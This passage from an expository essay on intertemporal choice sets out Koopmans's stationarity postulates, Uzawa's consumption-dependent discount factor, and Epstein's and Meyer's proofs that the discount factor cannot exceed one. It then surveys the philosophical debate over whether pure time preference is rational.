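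Elsewhere impatience can fail. Suppose an agent's outcomes are numbers from 0 to 20, and receiving c for ever has utility c. The agent values any other stream at its present outcome plus part of the gap between that outcome and the utility of the remainder. It counts 90 per cent of the first ten units of the gap and 10 per cent of anything beyond, whether the remainder's utility is higher or lower than the present outcome. This agent satisfies all five postulates. Suppose it will receive 12 in every period from the third on, and must have 0 in one of the first two periods and 1 in the other. The stream (0, 12, 12, …) is worth 9 + 0.2 = 9.2, so putting 1 in front of it gives 1 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 8.38. In the other order, (1, 12, 12, …) is worth 1 + 9 + 0.1 = 10.1, and putting 0 in front gives 9 + 0.01 = 9.01. The agent prefers to have the worse outcome first, because it counts little of a gap beyond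 ten units and having the 1 just before the 12s makes that gap smaller. If it will instead receive 0 from the third period on, it prefers to have the 1 first, since that stream is worth 0.1 and the other 0.09.

Popular accounts sometimes omit this restriction. The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, for example, states that anyone who satisfies the five postulates must have positive time preference, but the argument it sketches also assumes that value adds up over periods. Adding lotteries strengthens the conclusion. Epstein's *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (1983) finds impatience for every stream.

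### Time perspective

Koopmans returned to the subject with Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson in *Stationary Utility and Time Perspective*, a 1962 discussion paper published in a journal in 1964. Time perspective concerns how the difference in utility between two streams changes when both are postponed by one period and the same outcome is placed in front of each. Preferences have weak time perspective if the difference never grows, and strong time perspective if it always shrinks, much as two distant objects look closer together than two near ones.

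For instance, suppose two streams have utilities of 50 and 40, and an agent has γ = 0.9. Putting an outcome worth 20 in front of each stream changes their utilities to 65 and 56, so the difference falls from 10 to 9. Squaring every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, but the difference then rises from 900 to 1,089. Time perspective is therefore a property of the scale, and the five postulates do not determine which scale to use. Becker and Boyd report that Koopmans and his co-authors proved that a scale with weak time perspective always exists.

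Time perspective is also different from impatience. For the agent that dislikes large jumps, delay always reduces a difference in utility to at most 90 per cent of its size. The agent therefore has strong time perspective on the scale used above, but it sometimes prefers to have the worse outcome first.

### The condition that makes value add up

A further condition turns the aggregator into a discounted sum. The ranking of what happens in the first two periods must not depend on what happens afterwards:

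U(a, b, x) ≥ U(a′, b′, x) exactly when U(a, b, y) ≥ U(a′, b′, y).

The literature often cites Koopmans's 1972 work for the axiom that Asheim and colleagues call Independent Present, but they trace it to section 14 of his 1960 paper. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, prove that Independent Present, stationarity and some technical conditions are together equivalent to evaluating streams by a discounted sum with a constant factor between zero and one.

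The condition separates the first two periods from the rest, and stationarity extends this to the second and third periods, the third and fourth, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, utility is, by a standard theorem, a sum v₀(c₀) + v₁(c₁) + v₂(c₂) + …, at least for streams that agree after some date. When the first outcome is fixed, stationarity also requires v₁(c₁) + v₂(c₂) + … to rank the remaining outcomes in the same order as v₀(c₁) + v₁(c₂) + …, which is how they would be ranked if they started today. Two sums that give the same ranking can differ only by a common positive multiplier and added constants. So v₁ is γ times v₀, v₂ is γ times v₁, and so on, with the same γ each time. For a constant stream to have finite utility, γ must be below one.

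Someone who likes variety and wants to alternate between concerts and films prefers a film tonight if tomorrow is a concert, and a concert tonight if tomorrow is a film. This preference violates both the original independence postulate and the stronger condition, so the person's utility does not even have Koopmans's recursive form. The agent that dislikes large jumps violates only the stronger condition, because whether it prefers 1 then 0 or 0 then 1 depends on what it will receive later. Becker and Boyd attribute a similar objection to the economist John Hicks, who argued that what a person would give up now for more consumption at a later date should depend on consumption just before and after that date.

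### Uzawa's variable factor

In 1968 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a utility that is recursive but in which the discount rate depends on consumption. Geoffard (1996), in *Discounting and Optimizing*, writes it in continuous time as

U = ∫ v(cₜ) × exp(−∫₀ᵗ R(cₛ) ds) dt,

where v is the utility of current consumption and R(c) is the rate at which the agent discounts while consuming c. If R is constant, this is ordinary exponential discounting. The version for separate periods, with a factor B(c), is

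U = v(c₀) + B(c₀)v(c₁) + B(c₀)B(c₁)v(c₂) + …,

and its aggregator is v(c) + B(c)U.

Suppose an agent gets utility 1 from a lean year and discounts what follows it by a factor of 0.8. For a middling year the figures are 1.3 and 0.88, and for a good year they are 2 and 0.9. An endless run of lean years is then worth 5, and if such a run follows, the agent prefers a good year and then a lean one (6.5 in total) to two middling years (about 6.3). An endless run of good years is worth 20, and if that follows instead, the agent prefers the two middling years (about 17.9 against 17.3). The preference reverses because a lean year makes the agent care less about what follows, which matters more when what follows is good. These preferences satisfy the five postulates but not Independent Present.

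Kochov (2015) emphasises in *Stationary Cardinal Utility* that Uzawa's form still leaves out many preferences that the postulates allow. Under Uzawa's formula, swapping the first two outcomes leaves the product B(c₀)B(c₁) unchanged, so the preferred order of those outcomes can't depend on later periods. The formula therefore excludes the agent that dislikes large jumps, whose preferred order does depend on later periods.

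Economists have practical reasons to let the factor vary. With a constant factor of 0.95, a person who can always borrow or lend at 6 per cent interest wants to save without limit, because 0.95 × 1.06 is above one. At 5 per cent, the product is below one and the person wants to borrow without limit. A varying factor can prevent this, but economists disagree about which way it should vary. Epstein assumes that people become less patient as they consume more, partly because this helps an economy settle into a steady state, though he considers the opposite assumption equally reasonable in advance. Irving Fisher held that poverty makes people impatient. Magill and Nishimura show that if patience rises fast enough with consumption, a country below some critical level of capital will run its capital down to subsistence, while a richer country will keep growing towards a higher steady state. A large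 enough loan could lift the poor country above the critical level. Its decline without the loan is bad for its later inhabitants, but follows the best path by the country's own consistent preferences, so the varying factor has not caused a planning mistake.

### Which postulates are norms?

The postulate of best and worst streams is a convenience. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that Koopmans never said exactly which streams his conditions cover, and that the conditions unexpectedly force utility to be bounded. Their own theorem avoids this because the agent ranks only streams whose discounted utility is finite. For example, if consumption grows by 5 per cent a year and utility is the square root of consumption, discounted utility is finite only if γ is below about 0.976.

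Continuity is more than a technical assumption for endless streams, because its meaning depends on how one measures the distance between them. Koopmans's measure is fairly neutral. Another common measure treats two streams as close if they are close in enough early periods, however much they differ later. Becker and Boyd explain that continuity in this sense already makes the agent neglect the distant future. Even with Koopmans's measure, no utility function for all consumption paths can satisfy his postulates and also be neutral about timing, according to a later summary in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. It is hard to see why a rational agent must have a continuous ranking if that means having a preference about dates.

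Sensitivity is a more plausible norm. It excludes an agent that cares only about its long-run average and would accept any loss today for the smallest permanent gain. It is also very weak, since it requires only that the present matter in some case.

The independence postulate is reasonable if each period's outcome already includes everything that affects how good that period is. The proof needs to combine any present outcome with any future, so we can't accommodate the film-goer by counting "a concert after a film" as a separate outcome, because that outcome can't follow a concert. The postulate is a simplification for agents when what happens in one period affects how good another is.

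Stationarity supports the claim that the discount factor is constant, because it requires the agent to use the same aggregator at every date. It suits an agent whose prospects look the same after each period. The fixed-lifetime agent violates stationarity but still carries out every plan, so stationarity is a norm only for agents who have no reason to treat one date differently from another.

The five postulates do not establish that value adds up over periods or that the discount factor is the same whatever the agent consumes, since Uzawa's agent satisfies all of them. They support a factor below one only on constant streams, and only with the added assumptions of smoothness and a preference for more. The rest of the case for a constant γ depends on Independent Present. Bleichrodt and colleagues find Koopmans's conditions "exceptionally appealing", but Asheim and colleagues single out Independent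 Present as ethically questionable. They consider streams in which the present generation is better off than all later ones, such as 10 now and 5 for ever after. If the present generation gives up 2 so that every later generation gains 0.1, a discounted sum with γ = 0.9 and utility equal to well-being falls from 55 to 53.9. Asheim and colleagues hold that such a sacrifice cannot make the stream worse, because the present generation is still the best off. They prove that this principle conflicts with Independent Present, and they construct recursive rules that respect it by weakening continuity. Under these rules, the present generation's well-being counts only when the future is better off.

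## How did Meyer and Epstein derive a discount factor of at most one?

Koopmans's postulates concern streams with certain outcomes, and they guarantee impatience only for some streams. Epstein showed in 1983 that if the agent must also rank lotteries over streams, the discount factor is below one whatever the agent consumes, though it can still vary with present consumption. Richard Meyer had derived a similar limit in a 1976 textbook chapter.

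In Epstein's model, an agent ranks lotteries over infinite streams of consumption, where consumption in each period is between zero and a fixed maximum. These include lotteries with infinitely many possible results. The notation (c, p) means that the agent consumes c for sure in the first period and faces the lottery p, postponed by one period, after that. Epstein makes four assumptions.

1. *Some strict preference.* There are two certain streams between which the agent is not indifferent.
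2. *Stationarity.* For at least one level of consumption c, the agent prefers (c, p) to (c, q) exactly when it prefers p to q.
3. *Risk independence.* The agent ranks (c, p) and (c, q) in the same order for every c.
4. *Continuous expected utility.* The agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function U over streams, and streams that are close together have nearly equal utility.

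Stationarity and risk independence resemble two of Koopmans's postulates but are stronger because they apply to lotteries. The agent that dislikes large jumps, which counts 90 per cent of the first ten units of a gap and 10 per cent of the rest, satisfies all of Koopmans's postulates. If it maximises the expected value of this utility, it is indifferent between 10 for ever, which has utility 10, and a coin flip between 0 for ever and 20 for ever. If an outcome of 0 comes before each, the certain stream has utility 9 and the coin flip gives 0 or 10, an average of 5, so the agent prefers certainty. If an outcome of 20 comes first instead, the certain stream has utility 11 and the coin flip gives 10 or 20, an average of 15, so the agent prefers to gamble. Its attitude to future risks therefore depends on what it has today, which violates risk independence.

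Risk independence makes it easier to revise a plan in a later year, because the planner needs to know what assets are left but not how much anyone consumed in earlier years. Epstein points out that a planner can ignore past consumption in this way if and only if risk independence holds.

### From lotteries to a discount factor

Stationarity and risk independence together imply that, whatever present consumption c is, the agent ranks lotteries over what follows as it would if they started today. The two utilities can then differ only by a positive affine change, so there are numbers v(c) and B(c), with B(c) above zero, such that, for every stream y that follows,

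U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y).

This is the aggregator of Uzawa's utility, only one of many that Koopmans's postulates allow. For this reason, Kochov describes stationarity as "remarkably powerful in stochastic settings." He adds that several commonly used models satisfy stationarity for streams without risk but violate it when combined with expected utility.

The size of B(c) is meaningful because the same function U appears on both sides of the formula. If the utility of the remainder had its own scale, we could halve all its values and double B(c) without changing any preference, so we could learn nothing about the agent from a factor above one.

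To isolate B(c), take two streams y and y′ and subtract. The term v(c) cancels, leaving

U(c, y) − U(c, y′) = B(c) × [U(y) − U(y′)].

So B(c) is the factor by which a delay of one period, spent consuming c, multiplies the difference in utility between two streams. We can measure this factor from an agent's choices. Suppose y is better than y′, and a delay will occur with probability p. One option gives the agent (c, y) if the delay occurs and y′ if it does not. The other gives it (c, y′) if the delay occurs and y if it does not. The agent is indifferent when p × B(c) = 1 − p, so p is 10/19 (about 53 per cent) if B(c) = 0.9, and 10/21 (about 48 per cent) if B(c) = 1.1.

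If the probability of delay is one half, an agent with B(c) below one prefers that the delay fall on the worse stream, while an agent with B(c) above one prefers that it fall on the better one. Unlike Koopmans's time perspective, this effect of delay does not depend on the scale of U, because an affine change of U multiplies both utility differences by the same number.

### Why the factor cannot exceed one

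Choose two streams with U(y) greater than U(y′), which exist by the first assumption, and suppose that B(c) is above one for some level of consumption c. Put c in front of both streams. The difference between their utilities is now B(c) times as large. Put c in front again, and it is B(c)² times as large. After n repetitions,

U(c, …, c, y) − U(c, …, c, y′) = B(c)ⁿ × [U(y) − U(y′)].

The right-hand side grows without limit as n increases. But U is bounded, so the difference between any two of its values cannot exceed the distance between its upper and lower bounds. Therefore B(c) cannot be above one.

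For example, let B(c) = 1.1 and let the two streams differ by 1 unit of utility. After 10 repetitions they differ by about 2.6 units, and after 50 by about 117. If utility runs from 0 to 100, the difference first exceeds 100 at the 49th repetition, which is a contradiction. A factor closer to one leads to the same contradiction after more repetitions, such as 463 when B(c) = 1.01.

The delay gamble shows what kind of preference this excludes. Suppose the possible delay now consists of 50 periods of c and has about a 1 in 118 chance of occurring. An agent with B(c) = 1.1 is then indifferent between getting the better stream only if the delay occurs and getting it only if the delay does not occur. As the delay gets longer, the chance at which the agent is indifferent falls toward zero. Bounded utility excludes this preference because it implies that the chance cannot fall below some positive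 limit.

In Epstein's main theorem, the boundedness of utility follows from how he measures the distance between streams. He divides the difference in each period t by 2 to the power t and adds up the results. Two streams that differ by 10 units in every period from the twentieth onwards are therefore only about 0.00002 apart. By this measure, the set of all streams is compact, which means roughly that any endless list of streams contains a part that closes in on some stream in the set. A continuous utility function on a compact set has a highest and a lowest value. Boundedness also ensures that every lottery in the model has a finite expected utility. If utility had no upper bound, a lottery could offer prizes that double in utility each time their probability halves, and the sum for its expected utility would grow without limit.

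The argument needs an infinite horizon too, because a last period would limit how many times c could be repeated. It also assumes that the agent ranks every stream one can write down, including those with a million repetitions of c.

### Ruling out a factor of exactly one

If B(c) = 1, repeating c does not change the difference between two streams, so boundedness gives no contradiction. The repetition argument therefore shows only that the factor is at most one. Epstein rules out a factor of exactly one in a separate step.

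Putting another c in front of the stream that consists of c for ever doesn't change it, so by the formula its utility equals v(c) plus B(c) times that same utility. If B(c) = 1, v(c) must be zero, and putting c in front of any stream then leaves its utility unchanged. If we put more and more c's in front of an arbitrary stream y, the result approaches c for ever by Epstein's measure of distance, because the part that differs moves further into the future. By continuity, the utility of the result must approach the utility of c for ever. But adding c's leaves the utility at U(y), so U(y) must equal the utility of c for ever. Since y was arbitrary, the agent is indifferent between all streams, which contradicts the first assumption.

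Because B(c) is always below one, applying the formula repeatedly gives Uzawa's discounted sum for the whole stream. Epstein shows that v and B are continuous, so B has a maximum, which is also below one. The weight on everything after period n therefore shrinks at least as fast as that maximum to the power n, and the sum converges. His first theorem also establishes the converse, that any continuous v and B, with B strictly between zero and one, describe preferences that satisfy the four assumptions, provided that v(c)/(1 − B(c)) is not the same for every c. That ratio is the utility of receiving c for ever, and if it never varied, the agent would be indifferent between all streams.

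Continuity by this measure already favours the near future, so one might suspect that the proof assumes its conclusion. Epstein addresses this in his second appendix by using Koopmans's measure instead, which is the largest gap between two streams in any one period. The set of streams is not compact by that measure, so continuity no longer implies that utility is bounded, and Epstein adds boundedness as an assumption. This is still weaker than Koopmans's postulate of a best and a worst stream, because utility may approach its bounds without reaching them. The repetition argument then works as before.

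The step that excludes a discount factor of exactly one no longer works, because a stream that begins with a thousand c's and then changes is no closer to the constant stream of c's than one that changes immediately. Epstein instead assumes that for every c there is some stream y such that the agent is not indifferent between (c, y) and y. If B(c) = 1, then v(c) is zero and the agent is indifferent between (c, y) and y for every y, so this assumption excludes B(c) = 1.

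The new assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. Suppose that consumption runs from 0 to 1, with v(c) = c² and B(c) = 1 − 0.1c. Receiving c for ever is then worth 10c, and every stream is worth between 0 and 10. A period without consumption doesn't change the value of the stream that follows it, since v(0) = 0 and B(0) = 1. A thousand empty periods followed by 1 for ever are therefore worth 10, the same as 1 for ever starting now. An agent with these preferences discounts only in periods when it consumes. It satisfies every other assumption of the appendix, including continuity by Koopmans's measure, and it is hard to identify a mistake in its preferences. Someone who would not mind a long dreamless sleep, provided that life resumed afterwards exactly as before, has preferences of this kind. The claim that the factor is at most one is therefore better supported than the claim that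 it is strictly below one.

### Impatience everywhere

Take two levels of consumption c and c′, and compare having c first and c′ second with the reverse order, when the same stream y follows in both cases. In both orders the weight on y is B(c)B(c′), so y drops out of the comparison. The utility of the first order minus that of the second is

(1 − B(c)) × (1 − B(c′)) × [h(c) − h(c′)],

where h(c) = v(c)/(1 − B(c)) is the utility of c for ever. The first two terms are positive because both factors are below one. The agent therefore always wants to have first whichever outcome it would rather have for ever, no matter what follows.

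Koopmans could show this only when the later periods were close to certain constant streams. Epstein concludes that the difference between their results arises because his agent ranks lotteries. He also considers whether his measure of distance explains it, but in the second appendix he gets the same result with Koopmans's measure. He calls the result an "intriguing demonstration" of the common view that uncertainty contributes to impatience.

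Both streams in the comparison are certain, so the result doesn't depend on a risk that death or anything else will prevent the agent from collecting the later outcome. Lotteries matter because ranking them by consistent rules limits the preferences an agent can have and excludes those with local exceptions to impatience. Even an agent that never faces a real gamble would have to be impatient if it ranked hypothetical ones in accordance with the four assumptions.

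Impatience can vary in strength. Epstein measures it by the rate of time preference on a constant stream, which equals 1/B(c) − 1. This rate is how much larger, as a proportion, a gain in consumption next period must be than a very small loss now to make up for it. The agent with lean, middling and good years has the following values.

| Kind of year | v(c) | B(c) | Utility of such years for ever | Rate of time preference | v(c) after adding 10 to every U |
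|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 1 | 0.80 | 5 | 25% | 3 |
| Middling | 1.3 | 0.88 | 10.8 | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| Good | 2 | 0.90 | 20 | 11.1% | 3 |

### What the agent's preferences determine

A corollary to Epstein's theorem is that the factor B(c) in this representation is unique, because it is a ratio of two differences in utility. The one-period utility v(c) depends on the choice of U. If one multiplies U by a positive number b and adds a constant a, v(c) becomes b × v(c) + a × (1 − B(c)).

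With a constant discount factor, this adds the same amount to v at every level of consumption, which changes nothing of interest. With a variable factor, the amount depends on the level of consumption. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding 10 to the utility of every stream. All preferences stay the same, but a lean year now has a higher one-period utility than a middling year and the same one-period utility as a good year. So v(c) on its own does not measure how good a year is. The utility of having the same kind of year forever does rank the years consistently, because the change adds 10 to each of those utilities.

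Epstein gives an example in which v(c) is −1 at every level of consumption, so v read as a reward would give the agent no reason to consume. The agent still wants to consume because consumption lowers the discount factor, which reduces the weight on all the −1s still to come. The factor is B(c) = 2.25/(1 + √c)², which falls from about 0.56 when the agent consumes 1 unit to 0.25 when it consumes 4.

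This agent owns capital that multiplies by a random number between 2 and 3 each period. For instance, the capital may double with probability 2/3 and otherwise triple. The agent's best policy is to consume the square of what it invests. With 30 units of wealth, it consumes 25 and invests 5. With 2 units, it consumes 1 and invests 1. In the long run, the amount invested stays between 1 and 2, however rich the agent was at the start, because high consumption makes it impatient and low consumption makes it patient. Epstein notes that a constant discount factor would in general give no such stable range.

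If the discount factor is constant, we can separate how good a period is from how much the agent cares about what follows. If the factor varies, how much the agent cares about what follows is still well defined, but v(c) alone doesn't determine how good the period is.

### The condition that makes the factor constant

The four assumptions allow the factor to vary. Epstein makes it constant by adding Assumption 5, the reverse of risk independence. It requires that the agent's ranking of lotteries over consumption in the first two periods not depend on the riskless stream that follows. When restricted to riskless outcomes, this is Koopmans's Independent Present. Epstein proves in his second theorem that, given the other four assumptions, Assumption 5 holds exactly when U is a discounted sum with a constant factor strictly between zero and one.

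His proof uses a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman about overlapping groups of periods, but there is also a shorter route from the formula he has already derived. For the first two periods and a remainder y, that formula gives

U(c₀, c₁, y) = [v(c₀) + B(c₀)v(c₁)] + B(c₀)B(c₁)U(y).

If we replace y with a stream that has a different utility, the agent still ranks lotteries over c₀ and c₁ the same way, by Assumption 5. The new utility must therefore be a positive affine transformation of the old one. Either the product B(c₀)B(c₁) is the same for all levels of consumption, in which case B is constant, or the part in square brackets equals a constant plus a multiple of that product.

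When B varies, this second possibility requires v(c) = K × (1 − B(c)) for some number K. Substituting into the formula gives U(c, y) − K = B(c) × [U(y) − K], so utility minus K is a product of one factor for each period. Since every factor is below one, the product shrinks to zero over an endless stream, and every stream has utility K. The agent would then be indifferent between all streams, which contradicts the first assumption, so B must be constant.

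Over a finite number of periods, the product does not shrink to zero, so utility can be a product instead of a sum. In *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, Harvey (1986) credits Meyer's papers of 1970 and 1972 with showing that independence between periods in both directions makes utility either a sum or one of two kinds of product. Epstein remarks that his model does not have this choice between sums and products because its horizon is infinite.

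If Assumption 5 were weakened slightly to apply only to lotteries over the first period, the discount factor could still vary, as long as B(c) was a constant plus a multiple of v(c). Epstein therefore regards the two-period version as an efficient way to state what a discounted sum requires. Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, make a similar choice in a model where the agent forms its own probabilities. They assume Independent Present to obtain a constant factor, and note that other economists drop it to let the factor vary.

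The assumption has a drawback when good or bad periods may come together. Suppose one coin flip gives either two good years or two lean years, and another gives either a good year followed by a lean one or a lean year followed by a good one. Both gambles give an even chance of a good or a lean year each time, and they differ only in whether the agent's luck is the same in both years. A discounted sum with a constant factor makes the agent indifferent between the two gambles, because it adds up the expected utility of each year separately.

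The agent in the table is not indifferent. If good years follow for ever, it values the first gamble at 17.3 and the second at 17.15, so it prefers to have its good years together and its lean years together. In Epstein's growth model, an agent whose discount factor falls as consumption rises has the opposite preference, which many people would share. Harvey describes this attitude as an aversion to "catastrophe", the outcome in which both periods go badly. Assumption 5 excludes people who would rather spread bad luck than risk having it all at once. They aren't making any obvious error, so the assumption is a poor candidate for a requirement of rationality.

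### Meyer's version of the argument

Meyer's derivation appears in *Preferences over Time*, the ninth chapter of Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, first published in 1976. The chapter covers decisions whose consequences arrive at several dates, such as the income from a long-term investment. It pays particular attention to when uncertainty is resolved and how far ahead to plan.

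According to Pitis, Meyer derived a formula like Epstein's, assumed that utility is bounded over arbitrary streams, and concluded that the discount factor is at most one. Pitis also reports that Meyer suggests forming lotteries directly from certain streams, as Epstein does, in section 9.3 of his chapter, and comments on the assumption of mutual independence between periods in section 9.4. That assumption excludes cases in which consumption at one date affects the value of consumption at another. Harvey cites the chapter for a different condition, under which the agent's trade-off between two periods depends only on how far apart they are. In Harvey's model, where value already adds up over periods, this condition makes the weights a constant factor raised to successive powers.

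Epstein does not cite Meyer, and Pitis presents the two proofs as one. Pitis's version repeats a state and action instead of a level of consumption, and adds a step. Pitis argues that if the factor for the repeated action exceeds one, that action's reward must be zero, since otherwise repeating it forever would have no defined utility. Repeatedly adding the action to the start of a trajectory with non-zero utility then multiplies that utility by the factor each time, so it grows without limit.

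Epstein's proof does not need this step. It compares two streams that both begin with the same repeated outcome, so the reward cancels whatever its size. The step also relies on the utility of an endless trajectory being the sum of its discounted rewards, which Epstein does not assume. If we assume only that each stream has a utility, the formula requires the utility of c for ever to equal v(c)/(1 − B(c)). This is a definite number even when B(c) is 1.1, although a peculiar one, since a reward of 1 would give a utility of −10. The contradiction comes only from comparing different streams. We can also make the reward of the repeated outcome zero without any argument, by choosing the zero point of U so that c for ever has utility zero.

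Both versions assume that the agent's ranking of future lotteries is independent of its past, which Meyer came to doubt. In "State-Dependent Time Preference", his chapter for Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, he called the assumption "too gross" for many cases and described people who satisfied it as "super-rational". He observed that people grow used to their recent standard of living and adjust both their hopes and their attitude to risk. Someone who has long lived on 30,000 pounds a year might accept a gamble between 30,000 and 50,000 instead of a certain 38,000, while someone used to 38,000 might refuse it. People may also enjoy prosperity more after hardship.

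Meyer's remedy was to summarise the past in a state, which he called a state descriptor. Two pasts share the same state exactly when they lead to the same ranking of lotteries over the future. He proved that the present state and the latest consumption determine the next state. For example, the state could be the standard of living the agent is used to, if each year's consumption raised or lowered it by a fixed rule. The affine step still works, so utility seen from one period equals a constant plus a positive multiple of utility seen from the next, but the constant and the multiplier may now depend on the agent's state as well as its consumption.

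Meyer did not derive a bound on the factor in that chapter, and his model gives no basis for one, because it has a finite number of periods and each period's utility function has its own scale. Even with infinitely many periods and a common scale, repeating the same consumption could change the agent's state, and therefore the factor, each time. In Epstein's proof the same factor multiplies the difference at every repetition, so a factor above one is enough for a contradiction. When the factor changes, the difference depends on the product of all the factors, and a factor of 1.1 in one state need not make the difference grow without limit if later factors are below one.

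## Is it rational to give later times less weight?

Epstein's agent is impatient because of the rules it uses to rank lotteries. Philosophers have mostly asked more directly whether the date of an outcome can by itself be a reason to care less about it. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, uses an example to separate three answers. Someone would rather have one cookie now than two tomorrow, mainly because now is sooner, but would rather have two cookies in eight days than one in seven. Temporal neutralists object to the first preference, because the person gives up a cookie just to have one sooner. Those who take exponential discounting as the standard accept that preference and object only to the combination, since in a week the person will presumably switch to wanting the single cookie at once. Permissivists think neither the preferences nor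 their combination is irrational.

### Neutrality and its critics

Temporal neutrality is the view that pure time preference is a mistake. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" (quoted in the philosopher Craig Callender's *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*). John Rawls agreed with Sidgwick. He allowed a person to give a later good less weight if it is less certain, or if the person's capacity to enjoy it will have changed, but not simply because it is later.

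In *Time Biases* (2018), Meghan Sullivan argues for neutrality largely from two principles: a rational agent prefers its life from now on to go as well as possible, and arbitrary differences do not affect its preferences. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes 10 units of utility now over 12 units two periods from now. It gives up 2 units and gains only an earlier date. A committed discounter might answer that the discounted total is the right measure of how well the agent's life will go from here. The first principle does not refute this answer, so the neutralist has to show that the difference in date is arbitrary.

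Neutrality implies that we should not prefer pain to be in the past rather than the future, which many people resist. Derek Parfit described cases in which people would rather have had a long and painful operation yesterday than face a short one later today. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who condemns a bias towards the near future must also reject this bias against future pain, and should be neutral about the past as well. Someone who is certain that it is reasonable to be glad when pain is over could instead conclude that some preferences about timing need no further justification.

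Permissivists start from cases where the options differ only in date. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, imagines someone who has opera tickets for either this month or next, all else being equal, and feels inclined to go this month. Lowry and Peterson (2016), in *Pure Time Preference*, hold that when two options have equal value, the values cancel out like equal weights on kitchen scales, which leaves no reason to be indifferent. This is persuasive for ties, but a discounter also takes 10 units sooner over 12 later, and those options are not equal in value. To defend that choice, a permissivist needs the stronger claim, which goes back to David Hume, that people can be irrational for having inconsistent preferences but never for what they care about. Greene thinks the whole dispute depends on this claim.

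Another defence is that a person's distant future self is less fully the same person. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this the best justification for discounting, but argues that its standard version supports only an exploitable form. That version bases concern for one's future on both psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories and intentions) and psychological continuity (an unbroken chain of such links). Suppose, for example, that continuity contributes a constant 0.5 to the weight on a future time, and connectedness contributes another 0.5 that shrinks by a tenth each year. The weight t years ahead is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ. The discount factor from one year to the next starts at 0.95 and exceeds 0.999 after fifty years. Since the person always measures t from the present, the relative weights of two future dates change as the dates approach,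 which can lead the person to abandon earlier plans.

### Callender's case against the exponential standard

Callender builds the best argument he can for exponential discounting and then rejects it. The argument is that preferences should be time-consistent, because a trader could otherwise exploit the person who holds them, and time-invariant, because it is arbitrary to care about a date in itself. Halevy's theorem implies that preferences with both properties are stationary, and stationarity together with some standard axioms gives a constant discount factor.

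He doubts both premises. He questions whether being open to exploitation makes anyone irrational, and he points out that people change for good reasons. Someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational. He cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in which 43.4 per cent of participants made inconsistent choices. Only about half of these people also violated stationarity. Inconsistency among the rest was associated with a shortage of cash after unexpected falls in income. A constant discount factor doesn't prevent regret either, since an exponential discounter with a very low γ can spend a fortune in one weekend, as planned, and regret it on Monday.

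Callender objects to time invariance, arguing that we can't separate pure time preference from everything that comes with the passing of time. People age, their tastes change in predictable ways, and they expect to die. In a world with our physical laws, time does not pass without such changes, so a rule that applies only to preferences about time alone would apply only to worlds very unlike ours.

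Greene replies that a preference can be irrational even if nearness is only one of its grounds. Suppose someone chooses a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it offers a higher chance of food poisoning. The low price does not make it rational to favor the higher chance of food poisoning. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, adds that a norm can apply to preferences that observers find hard to identify. In an example he takes from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome, yet prefers mountaineering to home, because staying at home after turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Maurice can deny that his preferences form a cycle by counting "home" as two outcomes, depending on what he turned down. If everyone could always do this, nobody would ever break the rule against cycles. Following Jamie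 Dreier, Smartt answers that there is a fact about which outcomes a person really distinguishes, and likewise about whether a person really cares about nearness.

These replies defend neutrality, but they don't support the exponential standard. If it is arbitrary to care about an outcome's date, the discount rate should be zero, not merely constant. Greene compares Callender's construction to defending a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who thinks all taxation is theft.

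Callender's later paper, *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting*, separates the two by distinguishing neutrality about the present, which means that preferences don't change merely because a different moment is now, from neutrality about the calendar. He identifies the first with time consistency and the second with time invariance, so together they require a constant factor but allow it to have any size. For a rate of zero, he proposes a stricter condition, under which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one prefers it even if the blue car would come at once and the red one in a hundred years. Stated in words, this condition rules out discounting, but his formula for it doesn't, because the formula compares two outcomes that arrive on the same date, and every exponential discounter satisfies that.

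How much weight an exponential discounter gives one outcome relative to another depends on which comes first and by how long, but not on the present moment or the calendar date. Rawls denied that something's being "earlier or later" is a rational ground for caring more or less about it, and his argument applies to exponential discounting too. Someone who accepts it has no obvious reason to keep a constant discount factor rather than give up discounting altogether. Anyone who rejects it can't use it to defend time invariance.

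Callender also discusses a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele, who defends the exponential form by putting every preference about particular dates into the utility of outcomes, as Strotz did with birthday champagne. The discount function then depends only on distance from the present. Callender likes this reply because it focuses on preferences that reverse as time passes. But this approach makes any time-consistent agent an exponential discounter, so requiring a constant factor adds nothing to requiring consistency.

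### Discounting for the risk of not surviving

A temporal neutralist can still discount for risk. A constant 1 per cent risk of death at each step gives exactly the same weights as γ = 0.99, about 90 per cent for a reward 10 steps away and 37 per cent for one 100 steps away. A neutralist who faces this risk therefore makes the same choices between dated rewards as an agent who faces no risk and has γ = 0.99.

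The match depends on knowing the size of the risk. Suppose instead that the risk per step is either 1 or 10 per cent, with equal probability, and never changes. The weight on a reward t steps away is then the average of 0.99ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ.

| Steps ahead | Weight today | Chance that the risk is 10%, if the agent survives that long | Risk of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 50% | 5.5% |
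| 10 | 0.627 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 25 | 0.425 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.305 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

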